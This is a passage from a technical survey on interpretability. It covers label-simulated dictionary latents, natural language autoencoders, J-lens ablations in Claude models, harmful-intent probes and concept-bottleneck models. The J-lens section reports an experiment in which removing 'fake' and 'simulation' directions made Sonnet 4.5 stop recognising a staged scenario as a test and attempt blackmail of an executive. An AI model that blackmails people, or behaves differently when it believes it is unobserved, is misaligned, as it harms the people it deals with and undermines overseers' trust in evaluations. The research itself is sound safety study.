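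Gao and colleagues passed the scaled values through the decoder and measured GPT-2's loss. The simulated latents beat a bigram baseline, but a baseline built from pairs of adjacent tokens is weak for a model that can use whole paragraphs of context. The patterns used as explanations were also simple, and Gao and colleagues expect more expressive ones to do better.

The loss was lowest for dictionaries with many latents in total and few active per token. Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction when the true encoder supplies the values, but fewer work better when the values are simulated, probably because simple patterns describe rare, specific latents better. A dictionary chosen for its small full-dictionary gap may therefore be a poor choice when activations are simulated from labels.

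### How well English labels predict latents

EleutherAI measured the three kinds of error separately, using the same Gemma 2 9B dictionary as in its test of keeping only the strongest latents. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder with a simulation based on the labels had almost completely destroyed the model's performance, so it turned to easier tasks.

In one task, Llama 3.1 8B received a latent's label and a 32-token text and had to judge whether the latent was active on the last token. For each text, it did this for all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones.

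| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Labels written from the strongest examples | 34% |
| Labels written from examples of all strengths | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for the task | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B as predictor | 44% |
| Predictor also sees each label's detection score | 57% |
| Predictor also sees each label's fuzzing score | 58% |

Giving the small model each label's reliability helped more than switching to a model almost nine times as large. Fine-tuning improved specificity but lowered sensitivity. Llama detected strongly active latents more often than weak ones, which matters because the strongest latents account for most of the reconstruction.

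The researchers then ran Gemma with only the latents that Llama had correctly identified as active, each set to its true value. This test was lenient because it excluded false positives and errors in activation strength. The KL divergence still varied greatly between texts, and it could exceed 10 nats when Llama missed some of the strongest latents, even if it had found more than half of the active ones.

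Specificity was about 90%, which sounds better than a sensitivity of 42% but does far more damage. Wrongly calling 10% of the dictionary's roughly 131,000 inactive latents active gives about 13,000 false alarms, against 21 correct detections among the 50 or so active latents. Here is how the balance changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 42%:

| Specificity | Latents wrongly called active | Share of predicted latents that are really active |
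|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,100 | 0.16% |
| 99% | 1,310 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 62% |

EleutherAI concludes that labels need a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%. In the test, with only 1,000 inactive latents per text, a specificity of 90% produced about 100 false alarms, and roughly one in six predicted activations was right. Detection scoring is even less strict. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, and a label that wrongly matches 10% of ordinary text looks excellent on such a sample.

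Raising the confidence required for a positive prediction doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 50%, Llama predicted about 9,000 active latents and caught 40% of the real ones. At 99.9%, it still predicted about 170, more than three times the true number, but caught only about 1% of the real ones. When the researchers set the threshold so that the expected number of active latents was 50, the predicted set usually contained no latents that were actually active.

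A wrongly predicted latent would do less harm if its output direction were close to that of a correct one. To check for such near misses, the researchers paired predicted latents with the active ones to maximize the average cosine similarity between their output directions. Even with this lenient pairing, they found no sign that Llama's wrong predictions were close substitutes.

Llama also rated how strongly each latent was active, from 0 to 9, using only latents that really were active. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.21 with the true values. Labels written from the strongest examples gave the highest correlation, although they were worse for detecting whether a latent was active. A label such as "places in France" may explain why a latent is active on a token without indicating whether its value should be 1 or 5.

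### Rewriting one MLP block of Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose carried out the complete test. They trained a transcoder on 8 billion tokens to reproduce the sixth-layer MLP block, labeled its 32,768 latents, and replaced the encoder with Llama's ratings. They simulated the latents only at the last token of each prompt, so the activations at earlier positions didn't depend on labels, and attention heads in later layers could still use them. Even with only one token simulated per prompt, 10,000 prompts required 327 million predictions.

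Llama's raw ratings were useless as activation values, because Llama predicted high values far too often. The average specificity was around 80%, which in this dictionary means about 6,500 false positives on a token with 32 active latents. Even 99% specificity would produce more than 300. With raw ratings for all latents, the loss was close to that of a model that had hardly been trained.

The researchers corrected the ratings with quantile normalization. For each latent, they work out how a rating ranks among all the ratings Llama gave and replace it with the true activation value of the same rank:

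$$\hat{z} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the rating, $F_{\text{pred}}(s)$ is the share of ratings at or below it, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the activation value at the same point in the true distribution. An average latent in this transcoder is active on one token in 1,024, or about 10 in 10,000. If Llama gives it a positive rating on 2,000 of 10,000 texts, normalization keeps roughly the top 10 and sets the rest to zero. This removes most false positives but also many true positives, since the real activations are often not among the ten highest ratings. After normalization, the researchers keep the 32 largest values on each token.

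They compared three ways of replacing a growing share of the latents. One simulated the latents with the highest detection scores first, another simulated randomly chosen latents, and the third set latents to zero without using their labels. Latents not yet replaced kept their true values. Simulating the best-scoring latents did only slightly better than zeroing at any share, and the difference was not statistically clear. Simulating randomly chosen latents did worse than zeroing, so for a typical latent, predicting its activation from its label was worse than assuming it is never active.

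Judged by Pythia's earlier checkpoints, the main results are these:

| Sixth-layer MLP block | Checkpoint with the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | about 25% of training |
| All latents simulated from labels | 10–15% of training |
| Output set to zero | about the same as full simulation |

Even perfect labels could only have raised the result from 10–15% to 25%, because the transcoder had already lost so much. If the loss follows the data term of the Chinchilla law, the transcoder's error does between half and two thirds as much damage as deleting the block, and labels can affect only the remainder. The percentages are imprecise because Pythia's loss on these prompts doesn't fall steadily during training.

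The zero baseline is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose describe it both as replacing the block's output with zeros and as predicting that every latent is inactive. These differ for their transcoder, because its bias and its direct linear map from input to output would still contribute to the output if every latent were set to zero.

### Why a label can do worse than nothing

A simple calculation shows how accurate a label must be to beat zeroing. Take a latent that has the same value $a$ whenever it is active, on a share $p$ of tokens. After quantile normalization, the simulated latent is active equally often and at the same strength. Let $h$ be the share of its activations that fall on the right tokens. Setting the latent to zero gives an average squared error of $pa^2$. The simulation gives

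$$\underbrace{(1-h)\,pa^2}_{\text{missed activations}} + \underbrace{(1-h)\,pa^2}_{\text{false alarms}} = 2(1-h)\,pa^2$$

This is smaller than $pa^2$ only if $h$ is above one half. The scaling factor that Gao and colleagues used would multiply the simulated values by $h$ and lower the error to $(1-h^2)\,pa^2$, which never exceeds the error from zeroing.

| Activations on the right tokens | Error with quantile normalization | Error with scaling added |
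|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Errors are expressed as multiples of the error from zeroing the latent. EleutherAI's predictor found only about 40% of active latents and produced thousands of false positives, so most labels probably fall below one half once normalization limits the number of positive predictions. That would explain why randomly chosen latents did worse than zeroing. The calculation ignores overlaps between latents, and squared error is an imperfect guide to loss. Still, part of the poor result may come from using uncertain predictions at full strength, and shrinking them would be an easy improvement to test.

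### Calibration and the residual stream

Quantile normalization needs good estimates of the distributions of both the true activations and Llama's ratings. Computing true activations takes little compute, so Paulo and Belrose used 10 million tokens for those. They had Llama's ratings for only 10,000 texts, in which many latents should be active just a few times. The loss became much worse when they used 1,000 texts.

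The result improved significantly when Paulo and Belrose took the true distribution from the test prompts instead of the 10 million tokens, and the rewritten model then did better than zeroing. They expect that 100,000 rated texts would make the two versions converge and that simulation would then beat zeroing in the ordinary version too, but they lacked the resources to check. The improved figure is probably too favorable, because the distribution on the test prompts reveals how often each latent is active there. If a latent is never active on them, normalization sets all its activations to zero, whatever its label.

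Even the ordinary version uses some information from the encoder, which supplies the true distribution of values for every latent. A predictor given only the labels and the text would have no data showing that a latent is active on one token in a thousand or how large its values usually are.

Results for the residual stream were similar on 1,000 prompts. Inserting the autoencoder with its own encoder already reduced Pythia to the level of a checkpoint with about 10% of the training, and simulating the latents was again only slightly better than setting them to zero. This failure is more serious than the one for the MLP block because nothing bypasses the autoencoder, so when its latents are zero, the later layers receive only a constant at that position.

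Newer dictionaries would widen the gap between the full-dictionary run and zeroing. The autoencoder that Delisle and Tan trained for the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B raises the loss by only 0.08 nats when its own encoder supplies the activations, so repeating the experiment there could show much more clearly how much is lost when the labels supply them instead.

### A new description for every activation

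A dictionary label has to cover every text on which its latent is active, in a sentence or so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, drop the dictionary and write a new description for each activation. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models built from copies of the model under study:

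- The **activation verbalizer** receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **activation reconstructor** reads only this description. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one under study, and a learned linear map with a constant offset turns its final state into an estimate of the activation.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with supervised training on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They then train the two models together, using reinforcement learning for the verbalizer and ordinary regression for the reconstructor. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original activation, and a penalty keeps its writing close to its initial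 style.

Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The supervised start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

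*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructs layer 20 activations with a cosine similarity of 0.866, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. If both vectors have the same length, the error is about half as long as the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA trained on one model lost little explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

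These figures can't be converted into nats. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance and still raised the loss by 0.115 nats, so we can't infer from an FVE of 0.7 how badly the model would predict with the reconstruction spliced in. Testing this should take much less compute than simulating a dictionary, because an NLA needs only one description and one pass through the reconstructor for each activation, while Paulo and Belrose needed 32,768 predictions.

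### What reconstruction from text does to predictions

Figures for the model's predictions come from a smaller project built on the same method. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained what he calls a natural language transcoder on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It describes the change in the residual stream across all 24 layers in two or three bullet points, then reconstructs the change from them.

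| Measure on 5,000 test examples | After supervised start | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5.571 | 2.221 |
| Same most likely token as the original | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| Overlap of the five most likely tokens | 18.2% | 39.6% |

A KL divergence of 2.2 nats means that, on text sampled from the original model, the correct token would get about a ninth of its original probability on a geometric average. This is far worse than any full-dictionary run at a single layer of a comparable model, but the task is also much harder, because the written text has to convey everything the model computed between its input and its output. The result comes from a first attempt, in which the same very small model both writes the text and reads it.

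Hao also checked 100 of the descriptions for whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the claims about which tokens became more or less likely were correct. Each criterion held for 48 descriptions, but both held for only 20, compared with the 23 expected if the two were independent. A description that made sense to a reader was thus no more likely to be right about the computation. Typically, it correctly indicated that a date or a noun came next but gave the wrong one.

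Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how edited descriptions affect Claude's behavior. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words to match, and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's real activation made the model rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

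They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, which is closer to a label-simulated run. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", provided that the NLA described the layer where earlier work had found that the model plans the rhyme. A reconstruction can thus supply the content that determines one word, but a single changed word doesn't show how well it preserves the rest of the model's prediction.

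### Does the description carry the information?

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that carries information in word order or punctuation instead of readable meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with further training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered the explained variance substantially, but those changes also remove content.

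The researchers still found many false claims about the input text in the descriptions, and the rate stayed roughly constant through training. General claims about the subject were more reliable than names and quotations. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. False claims related to the subject also helped more than unrelated ones. If a text is about Korean historical records, naming a chronicle it never mentions still gives the reconstructor useful information about the subject.

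Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't test whether a description is true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation, and a description can provide this while misstating what the activation does, much as a phone number identifies a person without describing them. They interpret the editing experiments similarly: if changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changes Claude's answer, the activation has a causal link to the choice, but it could represent a belief, an instruction or a tendency toward one output.

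An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument. Researchers trained two NLAs, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and one from summaries that Claude deliberately made false. After full training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Claude judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims to be true and 0.7% of the second's.

False text may have worked so well because Claude had usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which concerns the end of the text, still reached 67%. Much of the explained variance may therefore come from identifying the last few tokens. Gao and colleagues' bigram comparison would be a useful control, since it would show how much better the full description does than the last token alone. The tested NLAs were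 small, though, and produced far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

A related objection is that the verbalizer may just restate the input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. Chalnev independently developed a method much like the NLA, and *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes that method's outputs as very lossy and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

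Text inversion is a serious problem for measuring how much of a model people can put into words. The reconstructor contains the original model's early layers, so it could recompute the activation almost perfectly from a verbatim copy of the input, and nobody would have learned anything about what the activation represents. A dictionary's decoder can't do this because it can only add up fixed directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer can't copy the whole input, since they trained on activations from texts longer than the maximum description length. But they see it quote sentences from the input, and a partial copy can still supply a large part of the activation.

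There is also evidence that the descriptions contain more than a model can report from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on identifying a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the document itself. The document did contain the information, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Qwen's activations evidently encoded some of this information in a form that Qwen couldn't report when prompted directly.

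Better reconstruction did not reliably make the descriptions more informative. Every measure Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques Qwen used on math problems. They suggest that the verbalizer drops useful content when other content helps the reconstructor more.

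Adding a separate reward for claims that another language model could verify against the text reduced the number of false claims. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. With the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

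## Which abilities suffer when nameable features are kept or removed?

A model can lose an entire ability and still predict ordinary text well. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that when they deleted the ten most active nameable directions at every token in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. Its accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

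### How average loss hides a lost ability

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from grammar, common phrases or repetition, and few depend on any particular skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires multi-step reasoning. On those tokens, the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and an altered model that can no longer reason gives it 1%. The loss on these tokens rises from 0.11 to 4.61 nats, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0045 nats. With Gemma's reducible loss of 0.85, the compute-equivalent fraction would be 97%.

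A larger gap is just as ambiguous. A gap of 0.1 nats, typical of a recent full-dictionary run, can mean that every correct token keeps 90% of its original probability, or that 2% of correct tokens fall from 90% probability to 1% while the rest are unaffected.

Even a mathematical guarantee about average loss is weak evidence about particular abilities. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an upper bound on a model's loss from measurements on the same model with a dictionary spliced in. They count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A dictionary could meet this standard even if splicing it in ruined most of the model's abilities.

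### Sufficient features and necessary features

A labeled-only run keeps the nameable features and deletes everything else. If an ability survives, the nameable features are sufficient for it, given the rest of the network. The opposite experiment deletes only the nameable features, which shows they are necessary for any ability that disappears.

Features can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. If a labeled latent and an unlabeled one both represent "spider", the model can use either to answer a question about spiders, so deleting the labeled one does no harm. Features can also be necessary without being sufficient. To say how many legs a spider has, the model needs to represent both the animal and the fact that the question is about legs. If only the "spider" latent has a label, the model fails when that latent is deleted and also when it is the only one kept.

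### Benchmarks with a dictionary in place

The available benchmark results come from runs that used the full dictionary, so a run with only the labeled latents would probably do worse. Chen and colleagues' splices lowered the three Gemma 2 models' scores on MMLU and HellaSwag by 1 to 6 percentage points. Both benchmarks offer four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The 2B model lost 21% of its MMLU score above that baseline, the 9B model lost 13% and the 27B model lost 3%. On HellaSwag, the three models lost 8% to 14% of their scores above the baseline.

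Multiple-choice scores can miss damage to a model's ability to write answers, because the model only has to rank the options. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders on a model that takes both images and text. On held-out data, they recovered about as much of the loss as autoencoders for text-only models do. With the reconstruction spliced in at the image tokens, the model's accuracy on questions about pictures dropped slightly. With the reconstruction spliced in at all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model failed to respond coherently to this unfamiliar kind of prompt.

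According to the study, the likely explanation is that the autoencoders were trained mainly on image captions and simple instructions, while the benchmark used complex multiple-choice questions. If so, the loss recovered did not reveal the problem because the researchers measured it on text similar to the training data.

Additional training can repair some of this damage. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves a general dictionary unchanged and trains 1,024 extra latents on that dictionary's errors in one specialized field. The extra latents improved both the reconstruction and the spliced model's performance in all three fields tested. Poor results on specialized text may therefore come from the dictionary's training data rather than from a limit on what dictionaries can represent.

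Studies of reasoning often keep the error term. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) looks for the latents behind reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it adds the error back so that its interventions don't degrade the model. This is a sensible way to find latents that affect reasoning, but it can't show whether those latents are sufficient without the error.

A label can also name an ability that the latent doesn't capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of them activated when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. For the others, a language model found unrelated texts that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. A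 labeled-only run could therefore keep all of these "reasoning" latents and preserve little more than the vocabulary that accompanies reasoning.

### What reconstructions lose about harmful intent

Another way to test sufficiency is to check whether the reconstruction preserves a particular piece of information. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. They trained one linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation) on activations from layer 20 and another on the dictionary's reconstructions of them.

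The 4,046 training prompts were harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, text designed to make the model comply. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as its word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not used to train the probes.

The researchers evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was for the probes on reconstructions.

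| Dictionary | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Gemma Scope, trained further on chats | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

Probing Gemma Scope reconstructions instead of the original activations makes a negligible difference on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe puts about 5% of pairs in the wrong order with the reconstructions, compared with less than 0.1% with the original activations.

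Probes restricted to a few latents had the same weakness. A probe using a single latent couldn't separate even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. The dictionary evidently had no single latent for "harmful intent".

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons. The dictionary may lack some of the directions that make up the concept, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The reconstruction may also represent misleading patterns in the training prompts as well as it represents the real signal, in which case training the probe would not favor the signal. The result concerns a single concept, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether Gemma would handle harmful requests differently if the reconstruction replaced its original activations.

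### A dictionary whose names come first

To test whether nameable features are necessary, researchers need features whose names they trust. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, named after that token. Researchers therefore don't have to train a dictionary or write labels.

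The method starts from a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

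$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model's output matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction at layer $\ell$ for one token. Moving the activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over texts removes effects specific to any one of them.

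These names describe a direction's effect on the output, while dictionary labels usually describe the input that activates a latent. The latent for words about reputation got a poor detection score but would be easy to name by this method.

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so an unlimited number of them could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, and call the set of activations these sums can produce the J-space. The J-space holds meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In those layers, about 25 directions typically improve the reconstruction more than random directions would, and together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

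### What Claude can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then deleted this part of Sonnet 4.5's activations. At each token, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the activation's component along each to zero. They did not delete any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because that could simply stop the model from writing its answer. They did this over three ranges of layers, which they call light, medium and heavy ablation, and removed random directions from the medium range as a control.

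At most positions in text like the model's training data, the deletion changed next-token predictions much less than it did on two-step questions. Where it did change them, the altered model usually wrote something plausible but generic. In one passage, the model had to infer the nationality of the botanist behind a species name to continue correctly, and after the deletion it no longer used that inference.

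The researchers also tested a range of tasks, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, intact, as a reference.

| Task | What the answer consists of | Sonnet 4.5 after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One of four options | Near its original score |
| Odd one out | One of the listed items | Near its original score |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | Words copied from a passage | Near its original score |
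| Sentiment | A category | Near its original score |
| CoLA (grammar) | Acceptable or not | Near its original score |
| Two-step questions | A new word | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | A new word or phrase | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies, Caesar ciphers | New words | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation, summaries, sonnets | New text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |

The researchers' explanation is that the surviving tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, while the others need content that the model has to infer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The TriviaQA result fits this poorly, since answering many trivia questions means recalling a simple fact.

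A simpler explanation for the results in the table is that the ablation may have deleted words the model was preparing to write a little later, since the researchers protected only the likely next tokens. The model failed every task where it had to produce words that weren't already in its context, while every task it could still do only required picking or copying an answer.

Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The altered model still continues ordinary text fluently, which also requires producing new words. And on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing out the steps requires more text, but the model no longer has to hold intermediate results internally.

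### Changing one concept at a time

Swapping single concepts gives more precise evidence. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "spider" component with an equal "ant" component, it answered 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer to match 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

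A direction that makes the model output "spider" might be only one of many that represent the animal. To check this, the researchers derived a direction for each middle step without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the J-space part at its original value so that later layers couldn't restore the concept there.

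A model can need a concept's J-space representation for one task but not for another. The researchers gave a model eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language in the J-space with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language somewhere without relying on the J-space for this task.

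Removing selected named directions can also change behavior that no test of text prediction would cover. In a staged scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed 28 directions with names such as "fake" and "simulation". The model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs before the removal and 3% after. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

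Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that most selectively copy J-space content from one token position to later ones. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. But it greatly reduced the model's ability to report a concept inserted into its activations. When asked what it noticed, the model gave correct reports 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads didn't lower the share.

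### Objections and limits

**Part of the result may come from the method itself.** The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to affect what the model reports about itself. Erik Hoel makes a broader version of this criticism in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, arguing that a theory of consciousness built only on what a system can report is trivial. He is criticizing the comparison with human consciousness, and the ablation results don't depend on that comparison. The way the J-lens selects directions also makes it harder to explain their effect on unspoken steps of reasoning as a product of the method, because the model never writes those steps.

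Another of Hoel's objections in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* is that an older method, the logit lens, already reveals much of the same structure. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, without the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it captures much of the structure, but on two-step questions, deleting J-lens directions changed the model's predictions about twice as much as deleting logit-lens directions, measured by KL divergence.

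**The deletions are imprecise.** *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, accepts the main claims and reports replicating them on Qwen 3.6 27B. But it notes that a J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so an ablation removes only a fraction of the concept and can disturb other things. A model may therefore still perform a task because enough of the concept remains, or fail it because the ablation disturbed something else.

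The review also found that on some Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. In Claude, the middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which Gurnee and colleagues use as evidence that the swap doesn't simply insert the answer. That evidence may be weaker in other models.

Each J-lens name is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not correspond to any small set of tokens. This could explain why swaps failed so often for number words. A list of active names also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another, and at some positions Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the names. They have no rule for predicting which tasks will need the J-space.

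**The part of the activation outside the J-space may be nameable too.** The J-space contains what the model is ready to put into words, which is narrower than what researchers can describe. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with autoencoder latents and found that most latents lay outside it. Those latents were mainly about syntax and bookkeeping, and many could have good labels. In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath reports using natural language autoencoders to read the part of Llama-70B's activations outside the J-space. He found that concepts inserted there affected the model even when it denied noticing them.

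### Loss and ability can move in opposite directions

Much of Claude's unwritten reasoning seems to depend on the J-space, but the J-space alone is very unlikely to be enough for predicting text. Splicing in only the J-space component would discard at least 90% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Gemma-2-9B loses performance even though it discards less than that.

A small set of nameable features can therefore matter little for average loss but a lot for some tasks, which makes the loss gap of a labeled-only run hard to interpret. Suppose one dictionary has good labels for syntax and bookkeeping but none for the middle steps of reasoning, and its labeled-only run loses only the 0.0045 nats from the example above. A second dictionary has labels for the middle steps but lacks some for bookkeeping, and its run loses 0.1 nats on easy tokens. With a reducible loss of 0.85 nats,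 the compute-equivalent fractions are 97% for the first run and 49% for the second, yet only the second might still answer correctly when asked how many legs a spider has.

Researchers could check this directly by comparing a model's accuracy on two-step questions when it runs on only the labeled latents with its accuracy when it runs on the full dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues have released their prompts, so they would need only a dictionary with scored labels and an open model that can answer the prompts.

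## Do models trained to predict through named concepts avoid the loss?

Training a model to predict through named concepts hasn't removed the loss so far. In this approach, developers choose the names first, rather than labeling latents after training, and train the model to express its final state in named concepts before it predicts anything. The main example, Steerling-8B, still uses an unnamed remainder in its predictions, and three quarters of its concepts had no name during training. Small models that its developers trained without the remainder were clearly worse at predicting text. Nearly all the figures for Steerling come from Guide Labs, the startup that built it.

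### Earlier concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. A classifier of bird photos, for example, estimates traits such as wing color and then picks the species from them. In 2022, other researchers loosened the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling, concept bottlenecks reached generative models in 2024 and protein language models in 2025, but at a much smaller scale than Steerling and with far fewer concepts. Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, are related, but give each word several sense vectors instead of using named concepts.

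### How Steerling splits its final state

The company had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tone. It then trained another model to mark which concepts occur in each passage of the training data. These are the supervised concepts, although a model, not people, made the annotations. Steerling also has 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned without annotations.

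After its last layer, Steerling has a final state $h$ of 4,096 numbers for each token position. Two small networks read $h$ and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction, and the state splits into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{supervised}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

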